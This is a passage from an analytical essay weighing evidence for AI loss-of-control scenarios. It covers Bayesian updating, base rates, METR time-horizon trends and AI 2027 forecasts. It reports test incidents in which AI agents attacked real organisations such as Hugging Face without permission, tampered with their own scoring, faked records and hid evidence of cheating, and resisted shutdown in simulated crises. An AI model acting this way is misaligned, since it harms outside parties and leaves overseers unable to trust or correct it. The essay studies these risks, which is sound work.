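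Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company is judging its own products, though it was discussing an independent review with METR. It also warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison, so they can't show that newer models are safer. We also can't use the figure of six in 141,006 to estimate how often a model attacks a real target when it finds one, because most runs may never have found one. Detection was slow. Anthropic found the incidents only in late July, though the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

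Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar incident in late July. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they came from "a few connected behaviors", so they aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence. Some involved deceiving real people. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), says the attempts failed and did no known harm.

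The institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive. It tested seven models with internet access and with the filters against misuse switched off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The 10 runs therefore don't show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, which suggests that people can still stop such agents once they notice them.

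People disagree about what the incidents mean. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and hiding information helped it do so. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted.

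These readings are compatible, because Carlsmith's point that power and resources help with almost any aim applies to ordinary tasks too. The disagreement is about whether more capable systems would go as far as taking lasting power, and the incidents can't settle that.

### The evidence for each step

None of the incidents occurred in ordinary deployed use, so the table lists tests that reached real systems as a separate kind of evidence, between controlled tests and deployed use.

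| Step | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company for days | Test that reached real systems | Evidence that AI could keep control of resources for months while people try to stop it |
| Unwanted goals | Some models tampered with their own scoring, even after training against cheating | Controlled test | A harmful aim that lasts beyond a single task and arises in normal training |
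| Unsanctioned action | Models from two companies attacked real targets without permission | Tests that reached real systems | How often this happens in ordinary use with safeguards on |
| Evasion of correction | Agents faked records of their actions, and models resisted shutdown in invented crises | Test that reached real systems, and controlled test | Sustained resistance to people who have noticed and are trying to stop it |
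| Irreversible harm | Arguments that a powerful AI would prevent people from regaining control | Theory | Any observed case, and a tested account of why every attempt at recovery would fail |

The evidence is strongest for unsanctioned action and weakest for irreversible harm. Unwanted goals are harder to assess. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score by means that OpenAI hadn't allowed, which is an unwanted goal in a narrow sense. An AI takeover scenario requires a broader goal, because an agent whose only goal is to pass one test has little use for power after the test ends.

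The review's grading rules leave much to judgement, as the Hugging Face attack shows. As evidence of reward hacking, the attack would probably earn "reasonable" on the first question, since the agents reasoned openly about tricking the scorer. It would earn "caution" on the second because it covers only hacking exercises. The third is hard to grade because the targets were real, but many tasks were impossible and one research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. A grade of "caution" there would leave the finding weakly plausible, while "reasonable" would make it highly plausible.

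### Whether the required phenomena have appeared

About eight months before the July incidents, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that none of the phenomena needed for an AI catastrophe had been observed. He listed three: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and "intractable lethal misalignment". He was criticizing *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

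The July incidents don't test the claim about self-improvement, because the agents were hacking, not designing better AI. El Louadi requires self-improvement to be "sustained, open-ended, autonomous". AI could do a large and growing share of AI research before meeting that standard, so the fact that no AI has met it yet doesn't show how far away that is.

El Louadi's charts are weaker evidence than they appear. One shows AI's errors falling smoothly, without the sudden acceleration he thinks self-improvement would cause. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that links computing power to error, so it would have been smooth even if AI had begun to do the research, as long as computing power kept growing steadily. Another chart shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending grew,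 but gains on any exam must shrink as scores approach 100%.

El Louadi's broad claim about strategic awareness no longer holds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work, reasoned about how OpenAI would score them and tried to hide evidence of cheating. El Louadi had cited models' flattery of users as a sign that they are too deferential to seek power, but these agents ignored an explicit limit on how to complete their task. The models' awareness was still patchy. The agents went to great lengths to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running, and Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. El Louadi doesn't say how much awareness would count, so a defender could still argue that these models don't have enough.

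El Louadi's claim about lethal misalignment still holds, since none of these incidents is known to have killed anyone and none shows a problem that developers can't fix. But he cites no measurements for his claim that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year". Anthropic's newest model stopping by itself is consistent with that claim, but one run can't establish it. He also argues that surveillance and the concentration of corporate power deserve more attention, which is a claim about priorities that these incidents don't test.

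### How far evidence should move an estimate

El Louadi concludes that the lack of observed cases calls for a "Bayesian update" towards scepticism. This means revising a probability according to how well each possibility predicted the evidence. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

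Suppose someone gives a 2% chance that a scenario's path is real, meaning that AI development will follow it unless something changes. The odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. They then see behaviour that is three times more likely if the path is real than if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 49, which is a probability of 3/52, or 5.8%. The evidence nearly triples the estimate, but the path is still probably not real.

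If there are 1,000 possible worlds, the path is real in 20 of them. If the behaviour appears in 60% of those 20 and in 20% of the other 980, it appears in 12 worlds where the path is real and 196 where it isn't. So the path is real in 12 of the 208 worlds where the behaviour appears, which is again 5.8%.

Choosing the ratio is the hard part. For the Hugging Face attack, it depends on how likely such an attack would be if AI were *not* heading for loss of control. Someone who thinks any capable agent with an impossible task will cheat should choose a ratio close to 1, while someone who expected developers to have trained this behaviour out of safe systems should choose a higher one.

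Related incidents also shouldn't count as independent evidence. The events at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all involved hacking exercises, and some of the same models appeared in more than one. Anthropic looked for its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. After the first incident, the others were less surprising and should move the estimate less. Treating all three as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a 2% probability to 36%.

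The sixty years without an intelligence explosion that El Louadi cites justify only a small update. For most of that time no computer could have started one, so both sides would have predicted the same result. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing no explosion by 2025 if the path is real, and a 100% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, which lowers an estimate of 2% to 1.8%.

### Why early steps move the final estimate less

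Evidence often supports only one step of a scenario. Suppose there is a 40% chance that future AI agents will often take serious unsanctioned action and, if they do, a 5% chance that this leads to permanent loss of control. If permanent loss of control can't happen any other way, its probability is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%.

Now suppose new evidence is three times as likely if the first step is true as if it is false. The odds on that step rise from 40:60 to 120:60, a probability of 67%, and the probability of the catastrophe rises to 0.67 × 0.05, or 3.3%. It would rise to 5.8% if the evidence were three times as likely under the whole path as otherwise. Even certainty about the first step could raise the estimate only to 5%, because the evidence doesn't change the 5% chance of the later steps.

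Sometimes the same evidence does affect later steps. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months, which is a reason to raise the estimated chance that people would detect a worse one too late. If companies tighten their controls in response, that is a reason to lower it. A reader should make these adjustments separately, because a general feeling of alarm can otherwise raise the estimate for every step at once.

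### Whether such stories can be proved wrong

El Louadi considers job losses and other present harms falsifiable but calls risks from superintelligence hypothetical. He and Heidy Khlaaf, who raises a similar objection, are right about a catastrophe scenario's final step, because humanity's survival so far doesn't refute a prediction about later systems.

Earlier steps can fail tests, however. The study with the best scores in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found that models did badly on tests of situational awareness, which many of these scenarios require. It would also count against the scenarios if models from several companies reliably stopped in controlled tests when they learned that a target was real, or if agents stopped breaking rules once their tasks were possible to solve.

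People who believe the stories can explain away such results by saying the models weren't capable enough yet, or that they recognised they were being tested and behaved well. Either explanation could be true. The reviewers themselves write that weak findings in current systems don't disconfirm the theoretical arguments, since the danger may appear only in more capable systems.

But nobody can use that defence freely and also treat bad behaviour as strong evidence. In the example with 1,000 worlds, seeing the behaviour raised the estimate from 2% to 5.8%. Under the same assumptions, not seeing it leaves 8 worlds where the path is real and 784 where it isn't, so the estimate falls to 1%. Someone who wouldn't have lowered their estimate after a clean result had no reason to raise it after a bad one. Likewise, a doubter who would have found a July without attacks reassuring can't dismiss the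 attacks as meaningless.

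## What base rates can and cannot say

A likelihood ratio can only revise an existing estimate, and the 2% in the examples above was invented. Many forecasters would base the starting estimate on how similar cases went, which psychologists call taking the outside view. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen take the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, instead of adding up the weeks for plumbing, tiling and painting (the inside view). The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, and the share that ran late is the base rate.

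In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff applied this method to the danger from AI more capable than people. He cites Kahneman and Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

Base rates are hard to apply because every case belongs to many classes. A smoker who runs marathons belongs to two groups with very different life expectancies. In arguments about AI, each side can pick the class that suits it, which critics call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff's own classes give probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He thinks the exercise is still worthwhile because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Narayanan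 and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and argue that AI extinction has no reference class at all.

### Five candidate classes

Doubters most readily place warnings of AI catastrophe in the class of failed predictions of doom. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, which suggests a probability close to zero for the latest prediction. This record is good evidence that sincere, detailed warnings are often wrong. But the class groups religious prophecy with arguments that outsiders can check, and any list of past extinction predictions will contain only failures, because people must survive to compile it.

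Past general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, have not caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that would have looked threatening at the time and used a formula that gives the next one a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of causing extinction after *n* harmless ones. His results for a fifty-year period range from 0.6% to 6.3%. The low figure comes from counting 81 separate inventions and the high one from counting about seven broad categories, so grouping the same history differently changes the estimate tenfold.

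Industrial accidents offer far more data. Freitas-Groff averages the rates of serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat, and gets 2.3%. One objection is that a car recall is very different from an extinction, and engineers learn from the accidents that they and their customers survive. Another is that engineers can measure failure rates in established industries, but nobody can for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this second difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large set of trials to draw on, and managers still had to decide whether to launch.

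Nuclear near misses suggest higher numbers. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of those odds implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 that year. But Kennedy was stating a belief, and the one in a thousand is an assumption. Something also stopped the disaster in each near miss, so analysts can't get a rate of disasters from a count of near misses unless they know how close each one came.

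The most alarming reference class is species that encountered a more capable species. About half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, died out after humans arrived. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts roughly 543 vertebrate species that disappeared since 1900. For the 29,400 species in that study, the background extinction rate would produce nine extinctions in the 150 years to 2050. Yet 543 is under 2% of 29,400, so most species have so far survived human dominance.

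Freitas-Groff also asks which newcomers belong in the reference class. The seven other great ape species are also intelligent, and he knows of no extinctions they caused. Spreading the megafauna losses over all eight great apes lowers the base rate from 50% to about 6%, and spreading them over 450 primates lowers it to 0.1%. The main objection to the whole class is that people design AI and can test it, which mammoths could not do with humans.

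Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight. His overall fifty-year figure is 3.75% as an ordinary average and 0.03% as a geometric mean, so the method of averaging can change the result by a factor of more than 100, even with the same classes and weights.

### Events that have never happened

If a class contains no catastrophes, the observed rate is zero, but treating the danger as zero would be rash. The French mathematician Laplace proposed a remedy known as the rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, its chance in the next trial is:

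(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The philosopher Norton recounts how Laplace applied this to the sunrise. Given 5,000 years of history, or about 1.8 million sunrises without exception, the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is about 1 in 1.8 million.

For an event that has not happened in *n* years, the formula becomes 1/(*n* + 2). AI research is about 70 years old if we date it from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. With no AI catastrophe in that time, the formula gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of one in the next year.

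The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe, not a best guess. If the chance is *p* each year, the chance of 70 years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)⁷⁰, which falls to about 5% when *p* is 3/70, or 4.3%. Any higher rate would make such a record even less likely, so 4.3% is called the 95% upper bound. The probability that the true rate is below 4.3% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what someone believed before seeing the record.

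Both results follow almost entirely from *n*:

| What *n* counts | *n* | Rule of succession, next year | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in which humans have existed | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0015% |
| Years since the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Years since the release of ChatGPT, rounded | 4 | 17% | 53% |

The last bound uses the full formula because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials. Nothing in the table depends on how AI works, so any machine that had been harmless for 70 years would get the same 1.4%.

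The unit of time matters as well. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the conflict with a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After *T* years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next *t* years is:

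*t* / (*T* + *t*)

For AI, with *T* = 70, this gives 39% by 2070. The figure is high for a record with no catastrophes because of an assumption built into the rule. With no data, Laplace's formula gives 1/(0 + 2), so an analyst in 1956 would have started with a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe within a year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* says that the rule usually overestimates the probability of unprecedented events for this reason, and recommends a lower starting probability based on reference classes or common sense. Sevilla and Erdil also warn against using their own formula when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait for the event.

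All these rules assume that the chance of a catastrophe stays the same from year to year. But as with El Louadi's sixty years without an intelligence explosion, most of the record comes from machines that could not have caused one. If AI systems have been able to cause a catastrophe for only the last two years, at a risk of 5% a year, the chance of having seen none would still be 0.95², or about 90%. The rules can also be too pessimistic, since better safeguards could lower a risk that used to be higher.

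### Natural extinction

The same reasoning works much better for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers, because people have faced them for as long as the species has existed. If the yearly extinction rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set *t* at 200,000 years, a cautious estimate of the age of *Homo sapiens*, and asked which rates would make survival that long implausible.

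If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so we can be less confident that the true rate is below that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival to 1 in 870,000. The rule of three is the same calculation with the chance of survival set at 5%, which gives a rate of 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000, for the 200,000-year period.

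Other evidence is consistent with this. A high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which makes the annual risk for any one species well below 1 in 14,000. Mass extinctions, including minor ones, have occurred only about once every 30 million years.

These bounds hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Our ancestors never lived with nuclear weapons or advanced AI, so their survival is no evidence about either, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress. The bound is still useful for comparison. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is at least 870 times the natural risk over the same period, if that risk is 1 in 87,000 a year. A claim that large needs strong support, but it can't be refuted by pointing to 200,000 years of human survival.

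### Nobody is left to record an extinction

People can count past extinctions of other species but not of their own, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whatever the true risk. This is an observation selection effect, in which the data include only the outcomes that leave someone to collect them. It weakens any argument that AI must be safe because earlier warnings of extinction did not come true.

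The bound on natural extinction appears to hold even though only survivors can observe their own history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or writing, before they could study their past. If extinction were very common, the few lineages that reached that step would mostly have done so quickly and would see a short history behind them. Ours is long, so high extinction rates remain unlikely. In the simplest model, the strictest bound changes by a factor of only about 1.2. The bound fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, because then every observer would see a long history regardless of the risk. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before groups elsewhere did.

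Physicists once overlooked this effect. Before a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State opened in 2000, they had to consider whether its collisions could set off a process that destroyed the Earth. They were reassured partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this argument was flawed, because observers would find their planet intact even in a universe where such disasters were common. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

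### A tiny probability is only as good as its argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the Brookhaven case to make a general point. When a report puts a catastrophe at one in a million, it gives the probability on the condition that the report's argument is sound. The full probability has to allow for a mistake, as the "other" category did for Froolow's model:

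P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.99 and the second is 0.01 × 0.01. They add up to about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the reported risk. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

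A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make serious errors when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the reaction of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

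Some quoted risks are far smaller than the chance of a mistake in calculating them, so they can't plausibly represent anyone's overall confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰.

The correction matters only for dangers with a believable path to disaster, so it doesn't forbid every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that because there is no plausible way for it to do so, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Whether AI has a believable path to disaster has to be judged from evidence about the steps. A second, independent safety argument also helps a great deal. If each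 argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 0.01%.

Confident predictions of doom need the same correction, but downward. Someone who argues for a 99% chance of extinction, but admits a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 10% in that case, should estimate about 81% overall. For a moderate estimate such as Carlsmith's original 5%, allowing for a 1% chance of error would change it by less than one percentage point.

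### Predicting an invention nobody can specify

Some sceptics reject the search for a starting probability. In a video clip from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called claims that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argued that such claims rely on machines building smarter machines, and that nobody can say exactly what operations this would require. If people knew, she argued, they would already have built those machines. She concluded that there is no rational basis for concern about AI becoming smarter than us.

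Häggström (2026), her colleague at the institute, transcribed the clip in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* and replied that the argument would apply to any technology that doesn't exist yet. If it were sound, economists couldn't forecast growth either, because growth depends on new inventions. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström writes that, by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was right to be dismissive and the 1939 letter in which Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs had no rational basis.

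Häggström is right that ignorance of the design doesn't justify ignoring the possibility. His examples are weaker evidence of how probable smarter-than-human AI is by 2030. Physicists had already split uranium in the laboratory before the 1939 letter, so they knew much of the mechanism. He also chose inventions that were eventually built, and a fair reference class would include those that experts thought were close but that never were. Hattiangadi's point about missing details is a good reason to doubt a precise date.

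The two may also mean different things by "smarter". In the research seminar *Artificial General Intelligence*, Hattiangadi (2025) distinguished intelligent behaviour from real intelligence and expected companies to build an "ersatz-AGI" that only mimics human intelligence and is incapable of moral action. The distinction matters in philosophy, but a machine that only behaved like a brilliant engineer could still design a weapon.

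### Which questions base rates can anchor

Base rates are most useful for events that have happened often enough to count and that leave survivors to count them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which is about a 2% chance per year. For events that killed 10%, the yearly chance is about 0.2%. Someone who predicts that AI will add a 5% yearly chance of a disaster that kills at least 1% is therefore predicting more than triple the historical rate. The same comparison is useful for forecasts of smaller AI disasters.

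Extending this trend to extinction would be a mistake. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. A disease that kills a tenth of humanity is far less severe than that, and there are no recorded cases in between from which to estimate how the odds fall as severity increases.

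The individual steps of a scenario are often easier to estimate from past cases than its outcome. In Larsen's virus story, past epidemics can help us estimate the chance that a new disease kills a million people once it is spreading. Product recalls give some indication of how often companies release things with serious faults. But we have no past cases for estimating how often an AI that can outwit its testers has harmful aims, which was the input that mattered most in the worked estimate.

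For the overall probability of extinction, Freitas-Groff recommends starting from his figures and adjusting them. The starting point still matters a great deal. If two people start at his averages of 0.03% and 4%, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, they end up at 0.09% and 11%. To raise the first person's estimate to 4%, the evidence would have to be nearly 140 times as likely if the danger is real.

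## What trend data can and cannot say

People who find base rates too vague for AI often turn to measurements of AI itself, which show fast improvement. Arguments from these trends to disaster usually treat four inferences as one: scores will keep rising as they have, systems with high scores can do real work, systems that do real work can take over AI research, and automated AI research will end in catastrophe. Researchers have collected a lot of data on scores, less on real work and AI research, and very little on catastrophe.

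### How METR measures time horizons

Most AI tests soon become useless for tracking progress. Once models get nearly everything right, researchers need a harder test, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR avoided this problem by rating tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from snippets of software work that take a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. METR runs a model on the tasks, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as they get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

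A four-hour horizon means that an AI can complete tasks that take a person about four hours, at a given success rate, not that the AI itself works for four hours. Most of the test tasks involve software, so the AI can't necessarily do whatever a person does in an afternoon. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

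METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In May 2026 it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models fail few of the current ones. The full title of METR's November paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

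### How the period chosen sets the date

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is:

Days = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings. The table counts forward from February 2026.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Wait | Date reached |
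|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 340 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 500 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 (METR's original estimate) | 7 months, or about 210 days | About 800 days | April 2028 |

The dates differ by 15 months, mainly because the trend lines start at different points. The recent period is the better guide if the change in 2024 was lasting, and otherwise the longer one is. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

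The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability at about the time models trained to reason step by step appeared. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working within those limits. If so, part of the acceleration reflects what companies chose to train for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

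Requiring more reliable work also moves the date. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours at 80% success. A working month is 5.4 doublings from there, or about 700 days at the middle rate in the table.

### The curve in the AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* gives roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the model's code and objected most strongly to the superexponential curve.

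The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the next ones take 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5 / 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value.

Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years of work, or roughly 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. Those doublings take 73 months at a constant rate but 37 on the shrinking schedule, so the shape of the curve roughly halves the wait. If AI could initially handle only tasks lasting 15 *nanoseconds*, the shrinking schedule would still reach ten years of work in 45 months, eight months later. The model's answer depends so little on what AI can do today that the data contribute little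 to it.

Titotal also found that the model left out important uncertainty. Every simulated run began at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had wide error bars. Every superexponential run used the same 10% figure, even though it was one of the most important numbers in the model. A shrinking delay between training and release also makes progress look faster than it is, because later models reach the public chart sooner after they are built. But the forecasters, in arguing for the curve, said that companies now release models sooner after training them and that public data therefore understate the acceleration.

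Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared and agreed to drop that argument. He accepted some other points, disagreed on method, and published a revised model in which the 10% could vary. Titotal thought most of the objections still applied. One defence of the curve is that it only has to hold until AI becomes a superhuman coder, when the model switches to a different method. The forecasters also argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, which may be true, though nobody had measured it.

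I think titotal was right that the model gave 2027 much less support than its charts suggested. That doesn't mean 2027 was too early, because a badly supported model can be wrong in either direction.

### From test scores to real work

METR's tasks have clear goals that a program or another model can check, while much real work doesn't. The task lengths also come from skilled programmers who weren't specialists in each task, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster.

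Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The models handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If ability at real work grows as fast as benchmark scores, AI will reach each real-world milestone about 15 months late at the 89-day rate, and nearly three years late at the seven-month rate. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But month-to-month comparisons can mislead, because staff may hand harder jobs to better models, which would hold down the success rate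 even as the models improved.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research without doing long tasks alone, since people can give it short ones and check the results. The speedup is hard to measure. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

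Counts of finished work have problems too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that researchers' output had therefore more than doubled, assuming each line was as useful and concise as before. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

METR's strongest evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

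The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes. How large the acceleration looks depends on the comparison:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
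| The same question with other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

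METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers rather than replacing them. In informal polls, employees rated themselves up to 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR treated these ratings as very weak evidence, with good reason, since the speed-up for the whole company was only twofold.

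Chan and Huamani noted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration in AI development might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. But progress could also speed up further as AI does more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent more gains in the next year, but had little confidence in that finding.

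Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published index scores support the 1.9, but the 80% rests far more on METR's judgement of material that outsiders can't see.

### The November forecast

Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its timelines again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Arithmetic gives the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The forecasters' model-based reproduction of *AI 2027* reached that speed only in about April 2027, so they described reality as five months ahead of the story.

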